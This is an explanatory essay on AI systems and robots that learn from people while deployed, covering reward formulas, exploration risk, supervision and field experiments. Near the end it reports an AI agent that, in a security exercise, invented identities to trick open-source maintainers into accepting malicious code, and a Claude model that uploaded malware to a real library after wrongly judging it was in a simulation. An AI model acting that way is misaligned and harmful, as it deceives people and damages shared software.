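# Safe deployment and supervision of AI systems that learn while acting among people

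## What it means to learn while acting among people

Some AI systems keep changing their behaviour while in use, based on how their interactions with people turn out. A program on Instagram used strangers' replies to learn which questions to ask, a coding assistant learns from what programmers do with its suggestions, and a delivery robot can learn from the people it passes in a corridor. The usual technique is reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that bring better results become more likely. The system makes errors as it learns, and these affect the people around it.

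Psychologists use "social learning" more broadly. In *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024) follow the psychologist Michael Tomasello in dividing it into imitation, instruction and collaboration, and they find that the machine versions have mostly succeeded offline, on fixed datasets. A robot that learns by trial and error in a corridor can bump into people, a risk that learning from a fixed dataset avoids.

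In a hypothetical hospital, twenty delivery robots carry medicines and linen along the corridors. Together they meet people 2,000 times a day, or 100 times per robot, and their top speed is 1.0 m/s, a slow walk. The hospital is an open environment, meaning the developer controls neither who is present nor what they do. A patient on crutches or a running nurse may come around the corner.

### Trial and error, step by step

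A learning robot repeats a short cycle. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it this way: the robot observes its situation, takes an action, and then observes the next situation along with a reward, a number that measures how good the outcome was. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Learning means changing the policy to get more reward.

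Somebody has to write the formula for the reward. In *Incremental Residual Reinforcement Learning Toward Real-World Learning for Social Navigation*, Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026) wrote one for a robot that crosses a space full of pedestrians. The robot gets +1 for arriving and −0.25 for hitting somebody. At each time step when it is within 20 cm of a person, it gets a small penalty, which rises to as much as 0.025 as the gap closes. In all other cases, the reward is 0.

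The reward of 1 for an arrival and the penalty of 0.25 for a collision reflect a judgement about how bad a collision is. Suppose, ignoring the small penalties for closeness, that every trip ends in either an arrival or a collision. A robot that arrives once in five trips and hits somebody on the other four then receives a total reward of 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0, the same as if it had never set out. Training still reduces collisions, because a clean arrival receives a higher reward than a risky one. But a developer who thinks a collision with a patient is worse than four missed deliveries would have to pick a different number.

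To choose well, the system keeps an estimate of how much reward each action tends to bring, its value, and corrects the estimate after each experience:

new value = old value + step size × (reward − old value)

Suppose one of the invented hospital robots can either pass an approaching person on the right, with an estimated value of 0.50, or wait, with an estimated value of 0.45. The step size is 0.2. The robot passes without trouble and receives a reward of +1, so the value of passing rises to 0.50 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. At the next encounter it passes again but clips the person's elbow and receives a reward of −0.25. The value of passing falls to 0.60 + 0.2 × (−0.25 − 0.60) = 0.43. Because of that one bad encounter, passing now ranks below waiting, and the robot will wait when it meets the next person.

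Real systems extend this sum over more steps, because rewards often come several steps after the action that earned them. They estimate the return, which is the total of the coming rewards, with later ones counting for less. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021), a survey of physical robots that deal with people, gives the standard formula: G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ usually lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step counts for 0.81. Most current systems compute these estimates with a neural network, so a correction after one encounter also changes the estimates for similar situations.

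The robot that has switched to waiting will keep its estimate of 0.43 for passing as long as it waits, because it gets new information about passing only when it passes. The clipped elbow may have been bad luck, but the only way to find out is to pass again while somebody is coming the other way. Trying actions whose results are not yet known is called exploration. In epsilon-greedy, the simplest method that Akalin and Loutfi describe, the system takes the action with the best estimate most of the time and a random one with a small probability. If the hospital robots chose at random in 2% of encounters, 40 people a day would encounter an action that the robots had not estimated to be best. Most of them might never notice, but Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026), in *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering*, warn that needless exploratory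 movement can cause pedestrians discomfort or put them in danger.

### Who meets the errors, and when

How much a learning system's errors affect people depends on when its policy changes. In online learning, the system updates its policy from interactions while it is in use. The robot in the April 2026 paper by Nagahisa and colleagues adjusts its policy at every time step, from the latest observation alone, with a method that can run on an onboard computer. A visitor at 10:05 may therefore meet a policy that did not exist at 10:04 and that nobody has tested. Anyone present while the robot learns is exposed to its errors as it makes them.

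The quality of the policy during training matters as much as its quality at the end. In simulation, Nagahisa and colleagues started with a fixed policy that had collisions in 19.4% of runs, and reduced that to 1.2% after 100,000 practice runs. But two of the rival methods they tested collapsed partway through training from some random starting points, and their return dropped to zero. A collapse in a simulator wastes some computing time. The hospital robots would need 50 days to complete 100,000 runs, counting each encounter as one run, and any collapse during that time would happen while they were working in the corridors.

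Versioned learning separates learning from acting. The developer collects data while the model is in use, trains away from people, and releases the result as a new fixed version. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor does this for Composer, the model that writes code in its editor. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current version, turns the users' responses into rewards, computes new settings for the model, and tests the result. It releases the new version if the tests show no significant loss. Each round takes about five hours. Despite the "real-time" in the name, this is versioned learning, because each update is tested before it reaches users.

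Under this arrangement, every user of a version is exposed to whatever the tests failed to catch, from the version's release until its replacement. How safe that is depends on more than speed. Jackson and colleagues say that their training signal is noisy and needs large batches of data before progress shows. Cursor has enough traffic to supply those batches, but the invented hospital does not. Its robots would have only about 400 encounters in five hours, so a developer there would have to release far less often or accept versions based on very little data.

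A frozen policy does not change while it is in use. Its trial and error happened beforehand, usually in a simulator, where collisions hurt nobody. People therefore meet the same policy that testers examined, which is an advantage, but any remaining errors repeat. Flögel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Socially Integrated Navigation* that the social behaviour of most trained navigation robots stays constant until somebody retrains them. If a hospital's robots misjudge people on crutches in January, they will misjudge them in the same way in March, and the errors will keep affecting the same group of patients.

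One machine can combine these arrangements. *Online Context Learning for Socially Compliant Navigation* (Okunevich, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot controller with a lower layer that produces basic driving commands and an upper layer that learns online how to make them more sociable. In simulation, it beat the best earlier methods by 8% in the hardest scenarios. In a design like this, it matters which part can still change and how much that part can affect the robot's movement.

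### Three grades of social behaviour

Social behaviour means action that fits other people's expectations. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, try to define it more exactly for robot navigation. They call a robot socially navigating if it reaches its goals while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of those around it gets no worse, or even improves. They break this down into eight principles, including safety, comfort, politeness and attention to context. When considering what a system can learn, it is more useful to divide social behaviour into three broad grades, based on how much the system has to know about the people in front of it.

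The lowest grade is avoiding collision or offence. To do this, a robot needs to know where people are and how fast they are moving, and a program that writes to people needs to know which words would insult almost anyone.

The next level up is following a local norm. *From Learning to Relearning* (2021) defines social norms as standards of conduct based on widely shared beliefs about how people should behave in a given situation, such as passing on the right and not blocking people's path. They are usually unwritten. Francis and colleagues observe that without a norm there is no reason to prefer driving on the left to driving on the right, so a robot can't work out which side to take from geometry alone. It has to get the rule from the place where it operates. Once a developer knows the rule, writing it down can be easy. In their September 2026 paper, Nagahisa and colleagues subtract 0.25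 from the reward whenever the robot fails to keep to the required side.

The highest grade is responding to an individual's needs. The patient on crutches wants more room than the rule provides, and the running nurse wants the robot out of the way, on whichever side. Flögel and colleagues gave each simulated pedestrian a different personal space, which the robot had to infer from how the pedestrian moved. During training, the robot was penalized for entering a nearby pedestrian's space or moving at a very different speed from them, with the penalty averaged over all nearby pedestrians. The researchers report that the robot disturbed the crowd less than when it kept a fixed distance from everyone, though they had programmed the preferences it inferred.

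A system can respond to a person without learning from that person, though the two are easy to confuse. A policy with frozen weights can give one patient more room than another, as long as its observations include the difference between them. Online learning is one way to reach the highest grade, and it may not be the safest.

Flögel and colleagues set a stricter standard. They follow the sociologist Max Weber in calling action social when it is guided by the actions of others, and they conclude that a robot with fixed manners is not acting socially. That seems too strict for a hospital, where a robot that reliably keeps to the expected side already does much of what visitors want from it. *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2025) uses another division, which sorts the qualities of a robot's movement into comfort, naturalness and sociability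 but does not cover what the robot must know to produce them.

A higher grade does not always override a lower one, and a robot's task sometimes takes priority over politeness. Francis and colleagues mention a hospital robot that is bringing an emergency drug to a doctor. It may pass closer to people than is polite.

### How people differ from a simulator

In the simulations by Nagahisa and colleagues, a run ends when the robot hits a pedestrian or after 30 seconds. Only a number carries over from a collision to the next run. The simulated pedestrians move according to a fixed formula, so repeated encounters with the robot don't change how they behave, and the 5,000 runs don't disturb any real people.

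When a patient falls, nobody can reset the situation and try again. People also remember earlier encounters, so a visitor whom a robot startled on Monday comes back warier on Tuesday, and the second encounter does not repeat the conditions of the first. People adapt to the robots, too. Staff who notice that the robots always give way may start walking straight at them, and the robots will then be learning from behaviour that their own policy caused. Even without such adaptation, users' needs and preferences change over time, as Akalin and Loutfi note.

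People can also leave or stop reacting. Akalin and Loutfi report that human teachers give less feedback as learning goes on, out of boredom or fatigue, and that they give more praise than punishment. In one set of experiments they describe, the teacher stroked a Sony AIBO robot dog to reward it and tapped it to punish it, and after a while the feedback stopped. A learning system that treated the lack of feedback as approval would be wrong.

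Learning among people also raises the issue of consent. A programmer who opens Cursor has at least chosen the product, but someone walking down a hospital corridor to see a relative has not agreed to help train a robot and may not know that it is learning.

All this makes people hard to imitate in software. Jackson and colleagues train on real users because, they say, it is much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it. Whether this reason is enough to justify training a system among people in a corridor is a separate dispute.

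### Where errors can be limited

The developer can intervene at several points between a bad estimate and a hurt patient. In the hypothetical hospital, the developer can change the reward so that the penalty for a collision outweighs the reward for any delivery, or restrict the allowed actions so that the system never makes certain movements, whatever value the policy assigns to them.

The next consideration is the body's speed, its weight and how hard it can push. The simulated robots in the September paper by Nagahisa and colleagues choose a new action every quarter of a second. At 1.0 m/s, a robot covers 25 cm in that time, which is more than the 20 cm distance at which the reward formula begins to penalise closeness. At half that speed, it covers 12.5 cm.

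A human supervisor can stop any of the 20 robots or take over its controls, but only while watching that robot. Measurements can reveal errors that nobody complained about. The hospital can also decide how many people the robots meet. Starting with one robot instead of 20 cuts encounters from 2,000 a day to 100. The 2% of encounters that are exploratory fall from 40 a day to 2.

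## Field experiments in which systems learned from people's reactions

Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction*, let a program learn from strangers on Instagram for eight months. The program, which they call an agent, commented on a posted photograph with a question about it and waited for a reply. For example, it might ask someone who had posted a picture of a cake what type of dessert it was. It asked about 236,000 people one question each, or nearly 1,000 people a day.

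The answers trained a second program, a vision model that answers questions about photographs. Vision models usually learn from pictures that people have labelled by hand, which is tedious. ImageNet, a standard collection, required 14 million labels. Active learning reduces the work by requesting labels only for the examples that would improve the model most, but it assumes that somebody will answer every request. Instagram users can ignore a question they find dull or confusing, so the agent had to learn which questions people would answer as well as which would improve the model.

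### Turning answers and silence into rewards

The agent's reward combined the two aims:

R = α × interaction reward + (1 − α) × knowledge reward

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. The knowledge reward is the vision model's uncertainty about the answer, so a question about a deer has a high reward while the model cannot recognise deer. Once several people have identified deer for it, the uncertainty drops and questions about other subjects become more rewarding. The interaction reward is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely a question about a given photograph is to get an informative answer.

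In a lecture on the experiment, *The challenge with interacting with models*, Krishna gives examples of good and bad questions about a photograph of an elephant. The table uses invented numbers for three of these questions. Both rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1, and α is 0.5.

| Question | Interaction reward | Knowledge reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the grass? | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
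| What is in front of the elephant? | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Which hand is the person behind the guide holding up? | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.475 |

The agent would ask what is in front of the elephant. If α were 1, it would ask about the grass, a question that is easy to answer but teaches the model almost nothing. If α were 0, it would ask about the hand and probably get no reply.

The agent's training labels came from how people ordinarily responded to the questions it posted as comments under their pictures, and nobody was asked to rate the questions. A question became a positive example for the interaction reward if the reply contained an answer, and a negative one if the reply contained no answer ("What do you mean?") or nobody replied. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, learned from these examples to predict which future questions would get an answer.

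A person who doesn't reply to a system's question may have disliked it or may never have seen it. Counting every silence as a refusal gives both cases the same label. This discards some good questions, but it errs on the side of leaving people alone.

The positive labels were noisy too. A language model trained on 50,000 replies annotated by crowd workers classified whether each reply contained an answer. According to Krishna, its precision was 0.73 and its recall 0.67, so about a quarter of the replies it accepted contained no answer, and it missed a third of the real ones. These errors nearly cancel in the totals. If the model accepts replies to 33 of every 100 questions, about 24 of those are real answers. Those 24 are two thirds of all the real answers, so the true total is about 36. Individual labels were much less reliable than that total, which is one reason the method needs so many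 people.

The agent had no way to use some of what people wrote, such as corrections. In Krishna's example, it asks what the cat is doing, and the owner replies that the animal is a goat, trying to climb a tree. The agent also asked single questions and could not hold a longer conversation.

### Why the agent did not choose its own words

An agent that composes questions word by word has far too many word strings to search. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words gives 1,000⁶ = 10¹⁸ six-word strings, and hardly any of them are sensible questions. Krishna and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning needs hundreds of millions of interactions to find the useful ones, and that people will abandon the agent long before then.

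They therefore compressed the agent's choices before deploying it. They trained a decoder, a network that turns a list of 500 numbers into a question, on questions that people had written about pictures. During the eight months, the agent's policy chose only the numbers. The decoder stayed fixed, so the policy could learn which sort of question to ask without its grammar getting worse. The reward was also easier to use, because it applied to one choice instead of being divided among the words.

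To test whether this mattered, the researchers also ran a baseline agent whose learning could alter the decoder, so it could try any combination of words. It had both rewards, plus an extra one for grammatical sentences, but it started to produce incoherent questions. (Krishna's lecture illustrates the problem with "What umbrella is upside blue?") People stopped answering, and without answers the agent couldn't learn which questions were better, so it got worse. The researchers shut it down when its response rate fell to 6%.

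That failure is relevant to any system that explores among people. The baseline agent had to explore to improve, but its exploration drove away the people it needed to learn from. Restricting the agent's choices protected Instagram users from nonsense and made learning possible.

### What improved and what failed

For the full agent, with both rewards and the fixed decoder, the share of questions that received an informative answer rose from 22% to 33%, a relative gain of 50%. Krishna and colleagues also hired people to rewrite the agent's questions so that more users would respond, while keeping the original intention. The rewritten questions got answers 37% of the time.

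The vision model's accuracy on 50,104 test questions about social media pictures also rose, from 18.13% to 39.44%. Training on the same number of labels from existing datasets raised accuracy only from 11.24% to 17.45%. The Instagram data had an advantage because the test pictures also came from social media, but this similarity is part of the reason to collect data where a model will be used.

Two further agents each had only one of the rewards. The active-learning agent was rewarded only for gaining knowledge, and it came to ask long, hard questions, such as whether some tools were for a left-handed or a right-handed person. It asked 274,893 questions, got about 30,000 answers, and levelled off at an accuracy of 31.4%. The full agent asked fewer questions but got about 70,000 answers. An answer to either agent improved the vision model by about the same amount, so the full agent did better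 because more people replied to it.

The agent that sought only to get answers had the highest response rate of the four. It asked questions such as what time of day it was in the picture or what colour a shirt was, and the vision model learned little from the replies. The response rate was therefore a misleading measure of how well the agent did its job.

The published figures for the failed agents conflict. One sentence gives final response rates of 6% for the active-learning agent and 12.3% for the baseline. Two later passages reverse these figures. In one, the researchers report halting the baseline at 6%, and in the other, they cite the drop to 12.3% as evidence against active learning. The later passages are probably right, because each explains what happened to a particular agent, but they fit the counts only loosely. About 30,000 answers to 274,893 questions is 11%, whereas a rate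 that fell to 12.3% should average more than 12.3%. The mismatch would be smaller if 30,000 was rounded down from something nearer 34,000. Either way, both agents did far worse than the full agent.

The abstract has a smaller discrepancy. It reports a 112% gain in visual recognition, but the rise from 18.13% to 39.44% is a gain of 117.5%. A 112% gain would require a starting accuracy of about 18.6%. The abstract's other comparison, a 25.6% lead over active learning, matches the accuracies of 39.44% and 31.4%. Accuracy more than doubled by either calculation, so the error does not affect the conclusion.

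### How closely people supervised the agent

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, reviewed every question alongside its photograph before an Instagram user saw it. They flagged anything rude or offensive, and the agent posted only the questions they approved. The agent commented only on public posts and chose ones with common hashtags that invite engagement.

The agent also identified itself by beginning each question with "We are a computer science research project", and its profile carried the same message. The researchers tested whether disclosing that the questions came from an AI changed the response rate and found no statistical difference, so the novelty of talking to a machine can't explain the answers. A university ethics board approved the study, and people received a private message about it 48 hours after the question.

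A third protection was that the Instagram agent started every exchange. *Is This a Deer I See?* (2022), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, explains that users therefore could not organise to feed it abuse. Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, was more exposed and soon posted antisocial messages it had learned from users. Krishna concedes in the same article that the biases an AI might pick up from people still need a lot of research.

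He also says in the article that the agent retrains "every once in a while" on everything it has gathered, which makes the experiment closer to versioned learning than to online learning.

The experiment is evidence that a system can learn in an open environment while people check each of its actions, but it does not show how an unchecked agent would have behaved. Crowd workers handled the lowest of the three grades of social behaviour, avoiding offence, and the response rates do not show how many offensive questions they caught.

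The agent learned which kinds of questions people answer. Krishna and colleagues sorted its questions into 21 categories and found that, between the beginning and end of the deployment, it came to ask more about materials ("What are the light posts made of?"), colours and whether something was present, and less about counts, actions and reasons ("Why is the man wearing gloves?"). This agrees with earlier research on online behaviour, which found that short factual requests get more responses than vague ones.

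Krishna and colleagues treat a higher response rate as a sign that the agent understands a community's norms better. That is a generous reading, because people sometimes answer a question that annoys them and ignore one they don't mind. The agent did learn about Instagram users' expectations, but only those that affect whether they reply.

The burden on people was mostly the attention the questions took. About 166,000 of the full agent's questions and about 245,000 of the active-learning agent's got no informative answer. ELIA, a predecessor of the agent, had already asked over 400,000 questions on Instagram, according to the Brown Institute's *A 2018-19 Magic Grant Profile*. An experiment on this scale was defensible only because ignoring one odd comment takes a second or two.

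The same supervision would not work in the invented hospital, because a robot that waited an hour for approval, as an Instagram question can, would block the corridor. If each of the 2,000 daily encounters lasts five seconds and the robots choose an action every quarter of a second, people would have to approve 40,000 actions a day, each within a fraction of a second.

### A robot that learned to shake hands

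In an earlier experiment involving physical contact, Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2017, *Show, Attend and Interact*) had a robot learn to greet people over 14 days in an uncontrolled setting. Each day the robot collected experience by trial and error and then trained its policy on that experience. Akalin and Loutfi count the group's first version of this robot among the pioneering uses in social robotics of deep reinforcement learning, which combines trial and error with neural networks.

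The robot was a Pepper, a humanoid model with a head, arms and cameras. It had four possible actions: wait, look towards a person, wave, or offer a handshake. A follow-up paper, *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world* (2018), explains how the handshake worked. Pepper raised its right arm and held it out for three seconds. If a sensor on the hand detected a touch, the robot closed its fingers around whatever had touched it, "hopefully the person's hand", and said it was nice to meet you.

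A successful handshake earned +1 and an unsuccessful one −0.1. These numbers settle how pushy the robot will be. Suppose people accept an offered hand with probability p, and that the other three actions earn nothing. Offering a hand then brings an expected reward of

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 0.1 = 1.1p − 0.1

which is positive whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. A robot that follows this reward will hold out its hand even if nine people in ten walk past. With a penalty of 1 for a refusal it would need at least half of them to accept. The researchers' choice of 0.1 expresses a view that an unwanted handshake is a minor nuisance, and for a robot that stands still and waits that seems fair.

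Qureshi and colleagues conclude that after the 14 days the robot responded to people in a socially acceptable manner. The task was much easier than holding a conversation or crossing a crowd. All four actions were harmless by design, and contact happened only if the person reached out. Because the robot was trained daily, a poor policy could last at most a day before the next update, though that update was not guaranteed to improve it.

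### Learning a correction to a fixed policy

A delivery robot has to move among people rather than wait for them to approach. The April 2026 study by Nagahisa and colleagues, whose reward for crossing a crowd appeared earlier, handles this by keeping most of the robot's behaviour fixed. The fixed part is a base policy called the social force model, in which the destination attracts the robot and pedestrians repel it. A neural network learns a correction, called a residual, and the robot carries out the sum of the two.

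If the base policy proposes 0.8 m/s straight ahead, the network might add −0.3 m/s forwards and 0.2 m/s to the left. The robot then moves at 0.5 m/s forwards and 0.2 m/s to the left, slowing down and making room. The base policy gives the robot a rough way to reach its destination from the start of learning, so the network has to learn only where that policy goes wrong.

When Nagahisa and colleagues removed the base policy and trained the network from scratch, some training runs never improved. With the base policy, collisions in simulation fell to the 1.2% reported earlier, and the robot's crossing time fell from 10 seconds to 8.25. Collisions also fell, from 21.4% to 1.5%, when the simulated pedestrians followed a different formula.

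The method keeps no record of past encounters because it has to run on an onboard computer. Two other methods that stored and reused past experience, under the same residual arrangement, had collision rates of 0.1% and 0.0% with the first kind of pedestrian. Methods without stored experience had rates between 8.6% and 16.9%, including the two that collapsed during training. On these figures, the methods that store experience would look better for a hospital that didn't need to compute onboard.

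Learning can still be unsafe when the base policy is fixed. Nagahisa and colleagues describe no cap on the size of the correction, so a badly trained network could in principle cancel a sensible proposal from the base policy. In the example above, a correction of 0.8 m/s backwards would stop the robot, and a larger one would make it reverse towards anyone walking behind it.

### What happened with a real robot

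The robot in the physical experiment had first practised in simulation for 100,000 episodes, each a single attempt to reach the destination. In the simulation it met two cooperative pedestrians, who knew where it was and moved out of its way. The researchers then confronted it with two pedestrians who ignored it.

At first, the robot collided in 60% of 30 trials with physical pedestrians and 44% of 50 trials with virtual ones. Its practice had taught it to cut in front of people and rely on them to adjust. Hospital visitors who are looking at their phones would likewise fail to adjust to a robot.

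The robot then learned for 100 more episodes, driving across a real floor among simulated pedestrians. Software placed these pedestrians on the robot's map as if its sensors had detected them. Nagahisa and colleagues explain that having real people walk around for so long is highly impractical. Real people took part only in the tests before and after this training.

| Test | Trials | Collisions before learning | Collisions after learning | Average time before | Average time after |
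|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual pedestrians | 50 | 44% | 18% | 6.56 s | 7.30 s |
| Physical pedestrians | 30 | 60% | 40% | 8.75 s | 9.01 s |

The robot took longer after learning because it had started to wait for people to pass, which was the right behavior to learn. But the evidence that it collided less with physical pedestrians is weak. It had collisions in 18 of 30 trials before learning and 12 of 30 after, and with so few trials, a rough 95% interval for the change runs from 5 percentage points worse to 45 points better. The improvement with virtual pedestrians is large enough that it probably wasn't due to chance in the trials, although it rests on a single period of learning.

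Even after learning, the robot collided in 40% of trials with real people, a rate no hospital could accept. The simulator's 1.2% figure came from a different scene with more considerate pedestrians, so it is a poor guide to how the robot would perform in a corridor.

Nagahisa and colleagues report no safeguards for the physical pedestrians, and they do not count the collisions during the 100 learning episodes. As a rough estimate, if the collision rate fell evenly from 44% to 18%, about 31 of the 100 episodes ended in a collision with a virtual pedestrian. One robot in the invented hospital has 100 encounters a day. If those encounters were as hard as the ones in the experiment, the robot would hit about 31 people in the day it took to learn the same thing.

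### Steering a fixed policy with noise

The September 2026 study by Nagahisa and colleagues addresses the danger of exploration more directly. A network learning a correction explores by adding random variations to the robot's movement, some of which steer the robot into a pedestrian. The alternative is to let the robot explore only among movements that a previously trained policy would produce.

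That policy is a diffusion policy. It starts with random numbers, called noise, and refines them in a few steps into a velocity. Different noise can lead to different movements in the same situation. When somebody approaches in a corridor, the robot may pass on the left with one set of numbers and on the right with another. In a method the researchers call steering, the diffusion policy stays fixed while a small second network learns which noise to feed into it.

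To build the fixed policy, they first trained three policies by reinforcement learning in a simulated square with 30 pedestrians. They recorded 5,000 runs from each, discarded the failed runs, and trained the diffusion policy to imitate the rest. Combining three policies gave it more ways of getting through a crowd than any one of them would have. The second network could then choose among these ways, with the noise limited to between −3 and 3.

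The simulated tests ran each method for 5,000 episodes from each of five random starting points, with a top speed of 1.0 m/s. One scene had 15 pedestrians crossing a circle. The other was a corridor with five pedestrians, where the robot had to learn one of three conventions: keep to the left of people, keep to the right, or stay within 2.5 m of the centre line.

Steering learned all three conventions, which the fixed policy did not follow on its own, with almost no loss of ordinary competence during training. In the crowded circle, its success rate dipped slightly early on. The residual method reached a slightly higher final score but lost a good deal of performance during training, temporarily or for longer. A developer who compared only final scores would choose the residual method, although the pedestrians present during training would prefer steering.

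The researchers ran 500 learning episodes on a physical robot in a 6 m by 9 m area, again with five virtual pedestrians. The robot adapted to both the keep-left and keep-right rules while keeping its success rate fairly steady. The comparison method, a residual method that limited the size of its corrections, got a higher total reward, but its success rate dropped substantially under the keep-left rule.

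A robot can earn a higher reward while navigating worse because the penalty for breaking a convention is 0.25, the same as for hitting a pedestrian. A collision also ends the episode, so the robot loses the reward for arriving, but the convention still carries a lot of weight. If a robot gains more reward by obeying the convention than it loses by arriving less often, training will favor obeying it. The fixed diffusion policy counteracts this because the second network can only choose among movements that came from successful trips.

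The physical robot's speed was limited to 0.5 m/s by what the machine could do, not as a safety measure. Nagahisa and colleagues suspect that this limit made the steering method less effective, because at half the speed the fixed policy had fewer distinct ways to get around a pedestrian. If they are right, a speed limit that makes collisions less harmful can also reduce what this sort of robot can learn.

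Steering has the same weakness as the fixed decoder on Instagram, in that the system can select only from outputs it learned to produce in earlier training. If none of the recorded runs included leaving extra room for somebody on crutches, no choice of noise is likely to produce that behavior, and the developer would have to retrain the fixed policy.

The experiment also provides less evidence about learning from people than it might seem to, because no pedestrian taught the robot to keep left. The researchers wrote that rule into the reward and let the robot practise among simulated pedestrians with no preference for which side it took. They acknowledge that they have not yet tested the learning with actual pedestrians.

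### The four experiments compared

Only the Instagram agent and the handshake robot learned from the reactions of real people. The navigation robots learned around virtual people, and no real pedestrians took part in the September experiment.

| Experiment | What the system learned | Interactions | Supervision and limits | Cost to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues, Instagram agent | Which questions people answer | 236,000 questions in eight months | Crowd workers approved every question; fixed decoder; researchers halted a failing agent | About 166,000 questions without an informative answer, plus those from the failed agents |
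| Qureshi and colleagues, handshake robot | When to wait, look, wave or offer a hand | 14 days of encounters | Four harmless actions; training once a day | Unwanted offers of a handshake |
| Nagahisa and colleagues, April 2026 | To wait for pedestrians who ignore the robot | 100,000 simulated episodes, then 100 on a physical robot | Fixed base policy; virtual pedestrians during learning; no other safeguards reported | None during learning; collisions in 18 of 30 tests with real people before it and 12 of 30 after |
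| Nagahisa and colleagues, September 2026 | To keep left or right, as the reward required | 5,000 simulated episodes per test; 500 on a physical robot | Fixed diffusion policy; virtual pedestrians only | None |

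## Whether social behaviour has to be learned among people

The robot that learned to keep left practised only among simulated pedestrians. If simulation were always enough, nobody would need to deploy a partly trained system among patients and visitors. The dispute is over what a system can learn only from real people.

### The case for learning on site

Norms differ from place to place, sometimes within one building. Suppose that porters in a hospital swing beds around a blind corner near the lifts every morning at seven, and that staff habitually walk on the window side there. Neither the floor plan nor a dataset of pedestrians from a railway station would show this, but a robot that worked at that corner for a week would have many chances to observe it.

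The staff could tell the installer if it occurred to them, but much social knowledge is tacit, meaning that people act on it without being able to state it. Few people could give the distance at which somebody walking behind them becomes unsettling, though most would turn around or speed up at about that distance. A learning system can in principle treat such a reaction as a correction. A flinch or frown shows that the robot should have acted differently, even if nobody has ever put the rule into words.

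People are also hard to simulate, which is why Cursor trains its coding model on real users' sessions. Simulating a corridor takes little more than geometry and friction, but simulating a visitor means modelling habits, moods and attitudes to robots. The attitudes are the hardest part, because nobody has a recording of how visitors respond to a robot that hasn't arrived yet. Footage of people dealing with each other is a poor substitute, since somebody who steps aside for a nurse may refuse to do so for a machine.

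Finding out about the blind corner requires only observation, not trial and error, so a robot with a frozen policy could collect the data. To see how visitors respond to its own behaviour, the robot has to act among them, but the developer could still use versioned learning and collect responses to a fixed policy. These arguments therefore make a good case for collecting data on site but a much weaker one for online learning.

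### Upbringing and written rules

In a 2026 column for Mint, an Indian business newspaper, the technology lawyer Rahul Matthan makes the more ambitious argument that people learn good conduct through upbringing and consequences, and that machines will have to learn it the same way. His leading example is a software-security exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute gave to an AI agent. The agent invented an identity and tried to talk the maintainers of an open-source project into accepting a malicious change, instead of looking for weaknesses in the code. When a maintainer refused, it tried again under another name. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or explicitly told it not to.

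Matthan argues that a person given the same exercise would have known better, having learned from family, school, work and the steady judgement of others. People also want those around them to think well of them, whereas an agent seeks nobody's approval. He concludes that developers may have to raise their agents instead of programming them.

He is right that written rules don't guarantee good behaviour. Some AI companies publish long statements of principle, often called constitutions, for their models to follow. Anthropic published an 84-page one for its model Claude in January 2026. According to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), Neerav Kingsland of the company's internal think tank conceded that Claude does not follow it 100 percent of the time. In one case, the Claude model Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was using a simulated internet and uploaded malware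 to a real public software library. That mistake should also worry anyone who wants to train systems in simulators, because a system that has practised where its actions can do no harm has to recognise when it is acting in the real world.

Matthan draws too sharp a contrast between installing morality and raising a machine. A separate Mint article, *The world's first AI constitution*, explains that Anthropic trains Claude to internalise its constitution through reinforcement learning and self-critique, and that the company prefers cultivating judgement to enforcing rigid rules. This approach is already more like educating a machine than giving it a set of laws.

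The agent with the false identity also probably knew the norm. Language models learn from a great deal of writing about fraud, and most current ones would presumably say, if asked, that tricking a volunteer into accepting malicious code is wrong. If so, the agent knew the norm but its training failed to make it act accordingly. More time among people can teach a system a local custom, but a system that can state a norm and still breaks it needs a different reward or a limit on what it can do.

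Matthan's own remedies don't require a half-trained machine in a public place either. He mentions researchers who train models inside simulated societies, where the models learn norms from their peers' judgement, which is a kind of pretraining. He also describes new standards that would give agents a lasting identity and a record of their conduct, so that others could refuse to deal with an agent that has behaved badly. A reputation is a real consequence, but it affects an agent's conduct only if the developer has built the agent to respond to it, for example by including it in a delivery robot's reward. And a robot trained on the approval of a hospital ward would pick up the ward's bad habits, such as hurrying past slow patients, along with its good ones.

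### What a system can learn beforehand

The opposing view is that a system can get most of its social knowledge from text, recordings and simulators, and then operate with a frozen policy. Text contains advice on manners from many places, as well as many stories of people getting them wrong. Video captures some of the things people do but cannot explain.

Figure, a Californian humanoid robot company, relies heavily on video. Its *Project Go-Big* describes a robot that walks through cluttered homes in response to commands such as "Walk to the kitchen table". The robot learned this entirely from first-person videos recorded by people at home, with no robot demonstrations. Such footage shows how a person gets around a sofa, but not how somebody sitting on it reacts when a robot does the same.

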